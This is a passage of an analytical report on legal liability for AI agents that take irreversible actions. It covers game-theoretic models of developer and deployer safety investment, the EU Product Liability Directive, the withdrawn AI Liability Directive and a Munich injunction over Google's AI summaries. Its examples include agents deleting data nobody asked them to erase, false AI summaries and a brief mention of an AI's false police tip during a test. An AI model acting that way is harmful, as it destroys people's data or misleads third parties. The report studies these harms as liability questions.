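Permanent losses that courts don't compensate pose a similar problem, even when they are small. A legislature could raise damages for the losses that courts do compensate, which would discourage deployers from letting agents act alone but could also discourage them from offering recovery periods. If courts award nothing for a permanently deleted photograph and more than the actual cost of restoring a recoverable one, a deployer that offers a recovery period would owe damages for mistakes it could otherwise make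 for free. To avoid this, the legislature would have to apply the extra charge to permanent losses too.

### Can weak safety rules make AI less safe?

The two remaining models cover firms in a supply chain rather than individual users. They give conflicting predictions of what happens when regulators set a low safety standard for deployers.

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model a developer that makes a general-purpose system and a deployer (the paper's "domain specialist") that adapts it. A regulator first announces minimum safety levels for one or both firms. The firms then agree how to split their future revenue. Next, the developer adds some safety, followed by the deployer. A safer product earns more revenue, but each firm's costs rise with the square of the safety it adds, so adding twice as much safety costs four times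 as much.

In the simplest version, with revenue equal to the final level of safety and an equal split, the results are:

| Minimum safety level | Developer adds | Deployer adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Deployer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.4 for the deployer's product | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 for the developer's system, 1.0 for the deployer's product | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

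The second row shows the backfiring effect. Requiring the deployer to reach a minimum of 0.40 lowers the product's safety level from 0.50 to 0.40. Because the deployer must meet the minimum whatever happens, the developer stops contributing and still collects half of the revenue. Without the rule, a deployer left to do all the work would stop at 0.25, so the developer earns more by contributing. Laufer and colleagues prove that, with costs of this form, some weak standard for the deployer always has this effect unless one firm takes all the revenue.

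Standards for both firms can make the product safer and both firms richer, as in the last row. Without regulation, the firms could agree to these higher contributions, but the deployer invests last and would do less than it had promised once the developer could no longer respond.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) finds no backfiring. It considers one developer that supplies several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot to answer customers. The agencies bear the costs of accidents, such as fines and lost reputation. The developer owes nothing for accidents but can charge more for a safer AI model. It trains the AI model first, then negotiates a fee with each agency. The agencies add their own safety training and compete for customers.

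Each agency adds to the developer's safety work until the total reaches a fixed level. If that level is 100 units, an agency adds 40 when the developer has supplied 60, and 100 when the developer has supplied none. A minimum standard of 90 changes nothing because the agencies would exceed it anyway. A standard above 100 raises safety, but it also reduces profits and may lead firms to stop using the model.

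The difference comes partly from how deployers respond to a safer model. In Tsoy's model, each additional unit of safety training costs the same but prevents fewer accidents than the last, so a deployer does less training when the developer has done more. In Laufer and colleagues' model, every unit of safety brings in the same revenue, but each unit the deployer adds costs more than the last. Without a binding standard, the deployer therefore adds the same amount whatever the developer does. A binding standard forces the deployer to add more than it would choose, and the developer takes advantage of this.

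The developer's incentive to invest in safety also depends on when the parties negotiate. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the firms agree on their shares of revenue before either invests, so the developer can leave the work to the deployer without bearing any of the cost. In Tsoy's model, the two sides negotiate after the developer has trained the AI model. If the developer has done less on safety, the agency expects to spend more on it and will pay a lower fee, so the developer loses money.

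The storage example is somewhat closer to Tsoy's model, because delaying deletion is worth less once the developer has trained the model to be careful. A developer that charges a fee for access also has more in common with Tsoy's developer than does one that takes a share of its customers' revenue. Still, the backfiring result is a good reason to be careful with rules that apply only to deployers. The result concerns regulatory standards, but a negligence standard could have a similar effect. If courts required a recovery period from deployers and nothing from developers, a developer might decide it no longer needed to train its models to ask before deleting.

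Tsoy's result offers little reassurance about the worst harms. The model covers frequent, fairly small errors that decline predictably as firms collect more training data, and explicitly leaves out catastrophic risks. It also assumes regulators enforce their standards perfectly. The agencies respond only to accidents that cost them something, so losses that nobody traces to them don't affect their investment.

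Competition has mixed effects on safety in Tsoy's model. The agencies invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, because each hopes to take customers from the others. The developer may invest too little, because it receives only part of what its work is worth to the agencies. The agencies would all gain by together paying the developer to do more, but this doesn't happen because each negotiates with it separately.

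### When developers pass liability on in their prices

An extension of Tsoy's model makes the developer liable for some accidents. Suppose a deployer expects to pay damages of 10,000 a year, and a new law moves 4,000 of this to the developer. The developer raises its access fee by 4,000, so the deployer still pays 10,000 between damages and the higher fee. Neither firm's profit or investment in safety changes.

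How the law divides the 10,000 doesn't matter here because Tsoy's firms negotiate over the deployer's safety spending as well as the fee, and they consider the whole amount when they do. In the earlier storage example, each firm's share of the damages determined whether it took care, because each chose its precaution alone and considered only its own share.

Passing on liability is therefore harmless only if the firms can agree on precautions and check whether they were taken. Firms can realistically do this for a recovery period, but much less easily for the developer's training. This is why hidden investment makes developer liability valuable in De Chiara and colleagues' model.

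How the developer raises its price also affects deployers' caution. If it charges every deployer the same additional 4,000, a deployer that delays deletion now gains only 60% of what its precaution saves in damages, because the developer keeps the rest. A discount for deployers with recovery periods would restore their reason to take care.

A law that creates new liability, rather than moving existing liability from one firm to another, can raise or lower investment in safety. In Tsoy's model, investment rises with the product of the accident costs that training can reduce and, roughly, the profit margin before those costs. If the margin is 0.50 and the reducible costs are 0.020, the product is 0.0100. New liability that adds 0.010 to the reducible costs and takes 0.01 off the margin raises the product to 0.0147. If it instead adds only 0.002 to the reducible costs and takes 0.10 off the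 margin, the product falls to 0.0088. Making firms pay for accidents they can't prevent shrinks their business, which gives them less reason to invest in safety.

### When does an approval gate add care?

None of the models discussed here treats reversibility as a design choice, so applying them to approval gates and recovery periods requires inference. De Chiara and colleagues' model is the most useful for this purpose because checking a recommendation before acting on it is very similar to approving an agent's request.

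In the folder illustration, a liable operator checks recommendations when the system's accuracy is between about 14% and 89%. Below that range, the operator ignores the system, and above it, they trust it without checking. If the harm were 200 instead of 20, checking would remain worthwhile until accuracy reached about 99%. Approval gates for permanent deletions should therefore stay in place long after the same agent is reliable enough to edit documents unsupervised.

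The operator must also be able to recognise a bad request. With a harm of 20 and a check that costs 0.2, even a fully liable operator would check only if checking caught at least 11% of hallucinations. A person who sees only a file name and an "approve" button may catch no more than that. Showing them who owns the file and who last opened it would make the approval more informative, and might improve safety more than increasing their liability would.

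Requiring approval for an agent's actions mainly shifts blame if approval changes who pays for harm but rarely changes what the agent does. De Chiara and colleagues study a rule that makes operators liable unless they check the system's recommendation and find no hallucination, in which case the developer pays. The rule encourages checking, but some of it is pointless. Suppose deleting a temporary file is worth 50 to an operator, who would delete it whatever a check found. The deletion has a 1% chance of costing a stranger 1,000, so without a check the operator's expected liability is 10. The operator may therefore spend 2 on a check that could shift liability to the developer but wouldn't affect whether the file is deleted.

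A check that catches half of all hallucinations reduces the operator's expected liability from 10 to 5, so the operator performs it. A check that catches 90% would reduce it only to 9, which isn't worth the cost of 2. The operator deletes the file either way, but prefers the worse check because it is less likely to produce evidence against them.

Approval can also shift blame the other way, from the developer or deployer to whoever clicked "approve". This could leave everyone less careful. The developer no longer pays for mistakes, so it has less reason to make improvements that customers can't see. The operator has more to lose, but may have stopped paying attention after dozens of false alarms, or may believe that the system makes one mistake in 100 when it makes five. Liability encourages operators to check carefully only to the extent that they understand the risk. The approval step would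 be worth keeping if operators regularly refused harmful requests, but their approvals would be a poor reason to excuse the developer.

A recovery period can reduce the harm from a mistaken deletion even if nobody was paying attention at the time, but somebody has to notice the mistake before the period ends. Suppose a recovery period reduces the stranger's loss in the folder illustration from 20 to 5. Deleting the folder is then worthwhile even without advice, because the expected loss is 30% of 9, or 2.7, and the benefit is 4. If a system with 50% accuracy recommends deletion, a liable operator's payoff is 1.87 with a check and no recovery period, and 2.88 with a recovery period and no check. The operator would therefore pay up to about 1 per recommendation for the recovery period, and could stop checking.

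If the developer is liable, the operator's expected gain from deleting without a check is 3.50, with or without a recovery period. A recovery period would save the developer 1.88 in expected damages per unchecked deletion, but the deployer decides how long to keep deleted files. The developer could offer a discount to deployers that keep them longer. Without such an incentive, a recovery period is more likely if the deployer also pays for the harm.

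## Producers' liability under the new EU Product Liability Directive

In the EU, product liability law determines much of what an AI agent's makers owe to strangers. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), numbered 2024/2853, imposes strict liability on manufacturers and replaces a directive from 1985. Its articles contain the rules, and the numbered recitals before them explain the rules' purpose. Victims can claim more easily than under negligence law, but only for a short list of losses.

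### Which software and which firms

Article 4(1) includes software in the definition of a product. Under recital 13, software counts whether it runs on the customer's device, in the cloud or as a subscription service. An agent that deletes the wrong files can therefore be a defective product. Information is not a product, so the Directive does not cover an e-book with bad advice about deleting files. A chatbot's bad advice is harder to classify, because it is information that a product generates.

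The Directive would probably cover the storage deployer even if its own staff run the agent and it sells a clean-up service rather than the agent itself. Under Article 4(10), a manufacturer includes a firm that develops a product for its own use, and the Directive covers products that a firm puts into commercial use without selling them. A firm that puts its own name on somebody else's agent also counts as the manufacturer.

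The developer's model is a component of the storage agent. Under Article 8(1), the developer is liable only for defects in the model that make the agent defective. The deployer is liable for the whole agent, including any defective component it chose to build in. It is therefore liable to victims for defects in a model whose training it could not inspect.

An operator that only uses another firm's agent is not liable under the Directive, though it may face a fault claim under national law. The Directive uses "economic operators" to mean manufacturers, importers and other suppliers, not operators in the sense used here. If a manufacturer is based outside the EU, victims can also sue its importer or authorised representative in the EU. Distributors and some online marketplaces become liable only if they fail to name a responsible supplier within a month.

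Article 2(2) exempts free and open-source software that its makers supply outside any commercial activity. If OpenClaw, the assistant in the gym case, qualifies, its creator is not liable under these rules. A company that built OpenClaw into a paid product would still be liable for its defects.

A deployer or operator that buys a finished agent can become liable as its manufacturer by changing it. Suppose a dental practice buys an agent that sorts files and gives it a tool for deleting them. Under Article 8(2), the practice takes on a manufacturer's liability if this change is a "substantial modification" made outside the original maker's control. Product safety rules determine what is substantial. If they set no threshold, the change is substantial under Article 4(18) if it alters the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the maker did not foresee in its initial risk assessment,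 and also creates or increases a hazard. The practice can still escape liability by proving that the defect is in a part its change did not affect.

This definition gives makers a reason to leave risks out of their assessments. A maker whose risk assessment covers deletion remains responsible when customers add a delete tool, but a maker that never considered deletion can argue that the customer created a new product. That argument is weaker if deletion was an obvious use, because courts judge a product's safety partly by its reasonably foreseeable use.

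### Which losses count

Only individuals can claim compensation, not companies (Article 5). Article 6 limits their claims to death and personal injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data not used for professional purposes. Many of the irreversible things an agent can do cause harm outside these categories.

| What the agent does | Does the Directive cover the loss? |
|---|---|
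| Erases an allergy from a medical record, and the patient suffers an injury | Yes, Article 6(1)(a) |
| Turns off a home's heating, and the pipes burst | Yes, Article 6(1)(b) |
| Permanently deletes a family's photographs | Yes, Article 6(1)(c), but perhaps for little money |
| Permanently deletes a company's sales records | No |
| Permanently deletes a folder that a freelancer uses for both work and family | No, recital 22 |
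| Sends a stranger's savings to the wrong account | Probably not, because this is pure economic loss (recital 24) |
| Publishes a stranger's medical history | Not for the breach of privacy itself, though data protection claims remain available |

The Directive excludes property from compensation only if its owner uses it exclusively for work, but it excludes data with any professional use. If an agent destroys a freelancer's laptop, the freelancer can claim for the laptop but not for the mixed work and family files on it. The stricter rule for data is meant to avoid an excessive number of lawsuits (Recital 22).

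The Directive makes firms that sell AI agents under their own brand liable for harm to people, but not for financial losses. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) gives the example of JPMorgan, which leaves its clients to bear the losses that its AI agent causes.

Even when an agent deletes private data, the award may be small. Article 6(2) covers all material losses, such as the cost of recovering the files, but leaves non-material losses to national law. If the files are family photographs, most of the family's loss is non-material, because the photographs have almost no market value. Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues (2025) report in *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* that Germany's draft law left this question to the general principles of German civil law.

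Recital 20 also gives firms a reason to make deletion reversible. Losing data does not automatically count as a material loss if the victim can retrieve it at no cost, for example from a backup, or if a firm in the supply chain restores it. A deployer that can quickly restore a deleted folder will therefore usually owe nothing.

### Proving the claim

Under Article 10(1), the claimant must prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires (Article 7). Recital 30 makes this an objective test based on what the public at large can expect, so neither the maker's effort nor the victim's personal expectations determine whether a product is defective.

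Suppose a consumer's private folder disappears from the storage service. If the consumer presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the deployer to disclose relevant evidence, such as the agent's logs and test results (Article 9). If the deployer does not comply, the court must presume that the agent was defective.

The court must also presume a defect if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred, or if an "obvious malfunction" caused the damage in ordinary use. Recital 46 gives the example of an exploding glass bottle. An agent that empties the wrong folder looks similar, but the deployer could argue that the agent reasonably followed an ambiguous instruction.

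Article 10(4) may help the consumer more. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove a defect or its causal role, the claimant only has to show that the defect or causal link is likely. Recital 48 mentions machine learning and cases in which someone would have to explain the inner workings of an AI system. Once the claimant has established a defect, the court presumes causation if the damage is typical of that defect. Defendants may rebut all of these presumptions.

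These rules partly address the worry that deployers will keep fewer logs to avoid blame. A deployer has to disclose only evidence it has, so it doesn't breach Article 9 by failing to keep logs. But if the law required the product to keep logs, their absence creates a presumption of defect. Even if the law didn't require logs, their absence may help the claimant show that ordinary proof is too difficult.

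Victims have three years to sue, starting only when they know, or should know, about the damage, the defect and the firm responsible (Article 16). However, the right to compensation normally ends ten years after the product reached the market, or 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear (Article 17).

### Could a missing safeguard be a defect?

The Directive does not mention approval gates or recovery periods, so courts will have to decide whether their absence makes an agent defective. A claimant could argue that Article 7 makes design and technical features relevant and that deleted data count as damage, so the safety people can expect presumably includes some protection against accidental deletion, since computer users are used to having a recycle bin. The claimant could also cite Recital 32, under which a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should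 remain liable when that behaviour causes harm.

Recital 31 would make it difficult for a deployer to rely on warnings or blame an inattentive operator. Warnings alone do not make an otherwise defective product safe, so a notice that "the agent may delete important files" would not be enough. Foreseeable use also includes misuse that is not unreasonable, such as a mistake made by someone who loses concentration while using a machine. An operator who approves the fiftieth request of the day without reading it is behaving predictably. This supports the case for a recovery period, which still works when the operator is careless. It also weakens a deployer's claim that its agent was safe because a person had to click "approve".

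The deployer could reasonably reply that a product is not defective merely because a better one exists (Article 7(3)), so a rival's 30-day recovery period proves little by itself. It could also point to the needs of the intended users. Engineers who buy an agent to clear temporary test data may want immediate deletion and understand the risk, and an agent that requests approval for every step loses much of the autonomy its customers paid for. A manufacturer can also escape liability for a defect that results from complying with a legal requirement (Article 11(1)(d)), such as a duty to erase someone's data promptly. That defence would not cover deleting a file that nobody had asked the agent to erase.

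The AI Act may eventually strengthen some claims about approval gates. It requires human oversight for high-risk systems, and under the Directive, courts presume a product defective if the claimant shows that it breached a relevant mandatory safety rule. But *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that the EU has postponed the main deadline for standalone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. A file clean-up agent would probably not be high-risk anyway.

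For an agent with access to people's private files, the claimant has the better argument about recovery periods, because they cost little, hardly interrupt anyone and address a danger that every deployer knows about. The argument for approval gates is stronger where nobody can undo the action, such as a payment or a disclosure, but the Directive does not cover most of the resulting losses. In practice, the Directive gives firms a reason to add approval gates mainly where a mistake could injure someone, such as when an agent edits medical records.

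### Defects that arrive after release

Under Article 11(1)(c), a manufacturer can usually avoid liability by proving that the defect probably did not exist when the product reached the market. This defence suits a product like a kettle, which its maker cannot change after selling it, much better than it suits hosted software. Article 11(2) therefore removes the defence when the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update within the manufacturer's control. Under Article 4(5), a manufacturer has control for as long as it can supply updates.

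Suppose the developer updates its model, and the storage agent then becomes more willing to delete old folders. The developer can't rely on the original model having been safe. The deployer probably can't either, because a component update is within the deployer's control if it authorised or consented to the developer supplying the update. A deployer therefore has a reason to test each new version before using it, or to stay on one it has tested.

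The Directive does not require manufacturers to issue updates, but a manufacturer that could have supplied a necessary safety update and did not loses the defence that the defect arose later. Recital 51 makes an exception where the update is outside the manufacturer's control, for example because the owner did not install it. A developer that sells a model for customers to run on their own computers, and keeps no means of updating it, could still use the defence, but it would have given up the easiest way to correct the model.

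A manufacturer may also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect, even with the most advanced knowledge available while the product was under its control. This "development risk" defence is unlikely to help a firm whose agent deletes the wrong files, because researchers and users have already reported such mistakes. It might protect a developer from liability for a new kind of failure. Member states may remove the defence in some circumstances, and Freeman and colleagues report that Finland's draft law did not include it.

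### How the firms divide an award

If the developer and the deployer are both liable, their liability is joint and several (Article 12). Under Article 13, they owe no less when a third party, such as a careless operator, contributed to the damage alongside the defect. A court can reduce the award if the victim was at fault. A manufacturer might argue that a consumer was at fault for not keeping a backup, but that argument would be weak if the consumer never knew an agent had access to the files.

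Under Article 15, no contract or national law can limit or exclude a manufacturer's liability to the victim. A clause in the deployer's terms that caps its liability at 100 would therefore have no effect on a consumer's claim under the Directive. Recital 56 also rules out national ceilings on damages.

Firms can divide the cost among themselves through indemnities. Without an indemnity, the firm that paid can seek recourse from the others under national law (Article 14). A component maker has an additional defence and owes nothing if it proves that the defect came from the finished product's design or the product manufacturer's instructions. A developer would use this defence against a claim that the agent lacked a recovery period, because the deployer usually decides whether to include one.

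Under Article 12(2), a manufacturer that builds a small firm's software into its product has no right of recourse against that firm if it agreed to waive the right. This could help a start-up sell a deletion tool to the storage deployer, but it would also give the start-up less reason to make the tool safe. Victims could still sue the start-up directly. The main model developers are too large to benefit from the rule.

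### What the Directive does to the storage example

In the version of the storage example with incomplete damages, the developer dropped its training because a deletion cost a careless firm only 350,000 on average. Suppose the lost folders are private, and the Directive's disclosure rules and presumptions raise the share of successful claims from 50% to 60%, so that average damages rise to 420,000. Suppose also that courts treat each missing precaution as a defect, and that recourse puts the whole cost on the firm that omitted it. A developer that omits the training while the deployer takes care now expects to pay 4,200 a year, more than the 4,000 the training costs.

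If the lost records are business data, the Directive awards nothing. Many storage services hold both kinds of data, and the deployer is likely to use one deletion setting for all of them:

| Share of the loss in private data | Average damages | Developer trains | Deployer delays deletion | Total expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 420,000 | Yes | Yes | 12,000 |
| 75% | 315,000 | No | Yes | 13,000 |
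| 50% | 210,000 | No | No | 20,000 |
| 0% | 0 | No | No | 20,000 |

Consumers who share a service with many businesses therefore get less protection, although their claims are just as valid. The businesses would have to rely on contracts or fault-based claims, which could restore some of the missing incentive.

It may also be hard to tell which records are private. Suppose a photographer keeps couples' wedding pictures on the storage service. The couples value the pictures for private reasons, but the photographer uses them for work. Article 6 does not specify whose use matters, and recital 22 excludes data used even partly for professional purposes. A court could read this as excluding the couples' claims. Many third parties would then have no claim, because an agent usually reaches their data through a business's files.

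The incentives also depend on what a court considers defective. Suppose it treats every wrongful deletion as a malfunction, even if both firms took precautions, and the firms always split the damages equally. With average damages of 420,000, the first precaution would save the firm that took it only 2,100 a year, less than either precaution costs, so neither firm would take one. Victims could claim more easily but would suffer more deletions. Courts could avoid this by basing each firm's final share on the precautions it failed to take, but national law governs recourse, so the shares may vary between countries.

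### Which countries and products the new rules cover

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the Directive into national law. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a survey from about four months before the deadline, found that only Hungary, Lithuania and Croatia had finished. Twelve countries had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress.

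*Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) reports that the Bundestag adopted Germany's law implementing the Directive in October and that it applies from 9 December. Austria will probably miss the deadline. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reports that public consultation on the Austrian draft ended on 12 November and that the government had still not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December. Because the Directive does not apply directly in member states, a consumer in a country without a new law may have to rely on the old one for now.

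The new directive covers only products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December. The original cutoff was 9 December, which left a one-day gap until the Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected it. Earlier products stay under the 1985 directive, even if they cause harm years later. That directive left it uncertain whether software was a product, and did not list lost data as a separate kind of damage.

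An agent released in November 2026 could therefore delete a family's photographs in 2028 and still fall under the old rules. An update that substantially modifies the agent would change this, because recital 40 treats the modified software as newly released on the day of the modification. A security fix would not normally count as a substantial modification, but giving a read-only agent the power to delete files might, if the original risk assessment did not foresee that change. For services that change every few weeks, the parties may first have to argue about which update, if any, created the product that caused the harm.

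## Fault claims in Europe after the AI Liability Directive was withdrawn

Victims whose losses fall outside the new Product Liability Directive, such as a company whose sales records an AI agent has deleted, must rely on fault claims. They have to prove that a firm was careless and that its carelessness caused the loss. Each EU country has its own law on such claims. In 2022 the European Commission proposed to make them easier to win when an AI system is involved, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025.

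### What the proposal would have changed

The European Commission's *AI Liability Directive* (2022) was a draft law on how victims prove their claims. It would have covered any victim, including companies, and any loss that national law compensates, while each country kept its own definition of fault. The draft did not create strict liability or even reverse the burden of proof, because the Commission feared that doing so would discourage firms from using AI. A victim who could not show that somebody had been careless would still have lost. The Commission planned to consider strict liability and compulsory insurance in a review five years after countries had adopted the rules.

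Suppose an employer buys a recruitment agent, and the agent permanently deletes a qualified person's application. The AI Act treats many recruitment systems as high-risk, and under Article 3 of the draft directive, a court could have ordered the vendor or the employer to disclose evidence about such a system, even before the applicant sued. The applicant would first have had to ask for the evidence, be refused, and present enough facts to make a claim plausible. The court could have ordered only necessary and proportionate disclosure, and would have had to protect trade secrets. If a defendant disobeyed an order made during the lawsuit, the court would have presumed the breach of duty that the evidence was meant to prove, unless the defendant showed otherwise.

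Article 4 dealt with causation. A court would have presumed that the defendant's fault led to the AI system's output if three conditions held:

- The defendant had breached a duty of care directly intended to prevent this kind of damage.
- It was reasonably likely that the breach had influenced the output.
- The applicant had proved that the output caused the damage.

The defendant could have rebutted the presumption by showing, for example, that its fault could not have caused the damage. The details depended on the defendant and the system. In the draft's terms, the vendor is the "provider" and the employer is the "user".

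| | Provider, high-risk system | User, high-risk system | Either, other systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults that count | Breach of listed AI Act duties on training data, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and security, or prompt correction | Ignoring the instructions for use or monitoring, feeding in irrelevant data, or breaching another duty of care | Breach of any relevant duty of care |
| Can a court order disclosure? | Yes | Yes | No |
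| When does the presumption apply? | Unless the victim can reasonably get the evidence and expertise to prove the link | The same | Only if proving the link is excessively difficult |

The presumption would have applied to people using an AI system privately only if they had materially interfered with how the system operated, or had failed to set its operating conditions when they were required and able to do so.

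The presumption suited some precautions against irreversible actions better than others. Recital 25 gave the example of a firm that fails to keep a system within its proper area of operation, and the system then causes damage outside it. A deployer that gives an agent access to folders it does not need closely resembles that firm. A missing recovery period fits less well, because the agent would have issued the same delete command with one in place. The victim might not have needed the presumption in that case, since it is easy to show that a recovery period would have saved the file.

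Recital 15 of the proposed directive excluded damage caused by a person's own assessment and action when the AI system had only given information or advice. A deployer could have argued that an operator who clicked "approve" had made such an assessment. Cristina Frattone, in Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025), objects that people often rely heavily on a system's recommendation without examining it. She thinks courts could have narrowed the exclusion by drawing on an EU ruling about automated credit scores. If they had not, a deployer could have weakened victims' claims by adding an approval step that nobody took seriously.

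### The withdrawal and the calls to reverse it

Work on the draft AI Liability Directive stopped while the EU negotiated the AI Act. In July 2024 the Commission sent out an updated version, which, according to Bird & Bird's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn*, increased the responsibility of firms that deploy AI. National governments showed little interest. On 11 February 2025 the Commission adopted a work programme that listed the draft for withdrawal, and IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, quoted its reason as "no foreseeable agreement". The Commission approved the withdrawal on 16 July and published it in the Official Journal on 6 October (European Commission, *Withdrawal of Commission Proposals*, 2025). Parliament could have challenged this in court, but its Legal Affairs Committee voted against doing so on 3 December, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament's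 Legal Affairs Committee rejected proposal for legal action*.

Supporters of the withdrawal thought the draft overlapped with the AI Act, which already regulated safety, and the revised Product Liability Directive, which already covered software. The European Parliament's timeline of the proposal, *AI liability directive*, records that the committee for the internal market and consumer protection called the draft premature and unnecessary. CCIA Europe, a technology industry association, welcomed the withdrawal and asked for simpler rules in general.

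The AI Liability Directive would have overlapped only partly with the AI Act and the Product Liability Directive. The AI Act aims to prevent harm and lets authorities fine firms, but the fines do not go to victims. The Product Liability Directive does not cover commercial or purely financial losses, and Frattone points out that help with a fault claim would have been particularly valuable for these.

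Both sides also claimed to oppose fragmentation. According to IPWatchdog's *EU Commission Confirms that SEP Regulation, AI Liability Directive are Officially Scrapped* (2025), Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner for technology, argued that the directive would have led to different rules across member states. Axel Voss, the German conservative who led Parliament's work on the draft, told a committee that the EU already had "27 different liability laws", as Stieffatre reported for the news agency Agence Europe. Virkkunen was partly right, because the draft let countries define fault themselves and keep rules more favourable to victims. But withdrawing it leaves all 27 laws in place, so her argument is a better reason to replace the directive with a regulation, which applies directly in every country. In September 2024, a study for Parliament had recommended a regulation on software liability.

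The main argument against withdrawing the directive was that victims cannot see inside an AI system and may be unable to prove what went wrong. Frattone concludes that the withdrawal hurts victims more than businesses, because firms would have needed advice on each country's law even with the directive. Peter Craddock, a lawyer interviewed by IAPP, doubted that national differences usually change the outcome much. He may be right about the rules on fault, but a victim who cannot get the evidence will have trouble under any country's rules.

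Members of Parliament raised the issue again on 22 October 2026. Socialists and Greens called for new legislation, and the Green member Kim van Sparrentak wanted it to apply to testing and development (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Such a law would cover incidents like Anthropic's false police tip, which came from a test rather than a product in use. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish conservative, replied that the AI Act was enough. Jozef Síkela defended the withdrawal for the Commission, blaming "a big reluctance by the Council", where national governments vote (Soares, 2026, *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*). If he is right, a new proposal would face the same obstacle.

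### What victims rely on now

Without the directive, fault claims depend on national law, and countries differ even on which losses are covered. The main French rule requires anyone whose fault causes damage to compensate for it, without listing kinds of damage. The main German rule covers harm to listed interests, such as health and property, but generally not purely financial loss. A third party whose money an AI agent misdirected would therefore usually find it easier to bring a fault claim in France than in Germany. When harm crosses borders, the law of the country where the damage occurs normally applies, so a deployer with customers across Europe may face several standards.

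The victim also has to identify somebody's fault. When a system that nobody can fully interpret causes harm, it may be unclear whether anyone was careless. Mindy Duffourc, in Maastricht University's *The Withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive*, criticises the proposed directive for leaving this problem unsolved. She thinks national courts can adapt their existing rules case by case. This will take time, and until courts have decided some cases, deployers will not know whether they need a recovery period to avoid liability.

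The AI Act may help courts decide what counts as reasonable care. Under the Act, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, and firms using these systems must monitor them and follow the instructions. The rejected applicant could cite these duties as evidence that a careful vendor would have let someone review deletions, and that a careful employer would have assigned someone to do it.

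However, the duties do not apply yet. On 27 July 2026, six days before they were due to start, a regulation entered into force that postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Leaseurope, a leasing industry association, gives 2 August 2028 as the new date for high-risk systems built into products. The delay was partly meant to give firms access to the technical standards that turn the duties into concrete procedures, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*.

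If the recruitment agent deletes the application in 2026, the applicant therefore cannot claim that the employer broke the Act's rules on high-risk systems. A court could still treat those rules as evidence of what careful firms do, since the EU has written them into law. The employer would answer that the EU postponed them because firms were not ready. The argument is weaker still for the storage agent, which is probably not high-risk, and the customers would do better to point to common practice, such as keeping deleted files in a recycle bin.

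### A German court and Google's AI summaries

A Munich case shows how a national court can apply old rules to an AI system's mistakes. In January 2026 Google's search engine displayed AI-written summaries saying that a publishing house was known for dubious business practices. The system had apparently confused the publisher with unrelated companies. The publisher and a related company complained in February, first by email and then through Google's online form, but Google did not check the summaries against their sources. On 28 May the regional court, LG München I (2026), issued an interim injunction against most of the statements, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation.

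The court treated the summaries as Google's own statements because they drew connections that none of the linked pages made, and because only Google could influence the AI system and its algorithms. Google argued that users could check the summaries by following the links. The court replied that the chance to disprove a statement does not normally free whoever made it from liability. It also found that the AI Act did not help the publishers, because the Act provides only for a complaint to a regulator and leaves national remedies unchanged.

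A deployer might expect the same answer if it blames a customer for not checking what its agent did. But the court's reasoning about control is harder to apply when one firm develops a system and another deploys it. Google did both, so the court did not have to divide responsibility between two firms.

The publishers also did not have to prove fault. German law allows an injunction against anyone who causes an unlawful interference, even if they were careful, but damages normally require fault. An injunction works against a false summary because Google can remove it and stop repeating it, but it would do little for someone whose only copy of a file is gone. Victims of irreversible actions need damages, so they normally face the problem of proving fault.

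Schneier (2026), in *AI and Liability*, hopes that such rulings will force Google to make its summaries more accurate. He cites tests that found mistakes in about 10% of them. The Munich injunction alone gives Google a weaker incentive, because it covers specific statements about two companies and Google could comply by correcting those. The search already produced a different summary by the time of the ruling. Damages for each false statement would give Google more reason to prevent new ones. Google told Xpert.Digital (2026) that it intended to appeal.

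### The storage example when claims are hard to prove

Under the earlier negligence rule, a deployer that is the only careless firm expects to owe 10,000 a year for all deletions. If customers can prove only half of their valid claims, its expected liability falls to 5,000. The deployer still delays deletion, because doing so costs only 3,000, and the developer still has reason to spend 4,000 on training.

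But a fault claim normally requires proof that the carelessness caused the loss. A firm that is careless alone then owes only half as much, as under Kornhauser and Revesz's milder rule. The table assumes that claims against the two firms succeed or fail together, and that the firms split the damages equally if both were careless.

| A careless firm pays for | Share of valid claims proved | It expects to owe if the other firm is careful | Precautions taken | Total expected cost |
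|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every deletion | 100% | 10,000 | Both | 12,000 |
| Every deletion | 50% | 5,000 | Both | 12,000 |
| Deletions it could have prevented | 100% | 5,000 | Both | 12,000 |
| Deletions it could have prevented | 50% | 2,500 | Deployer's only | 13,000 |

In the last row, the developer saves money by dropping its training, whether or not the deployer keeps its recovery period. The deployer then keeps the recovery period, because it would expect to owe 3,750 if both firms were careless. If the developer had trained its model, the deployer would have dropped the recovery period, because it would have expected to owe only 2,500 without one.

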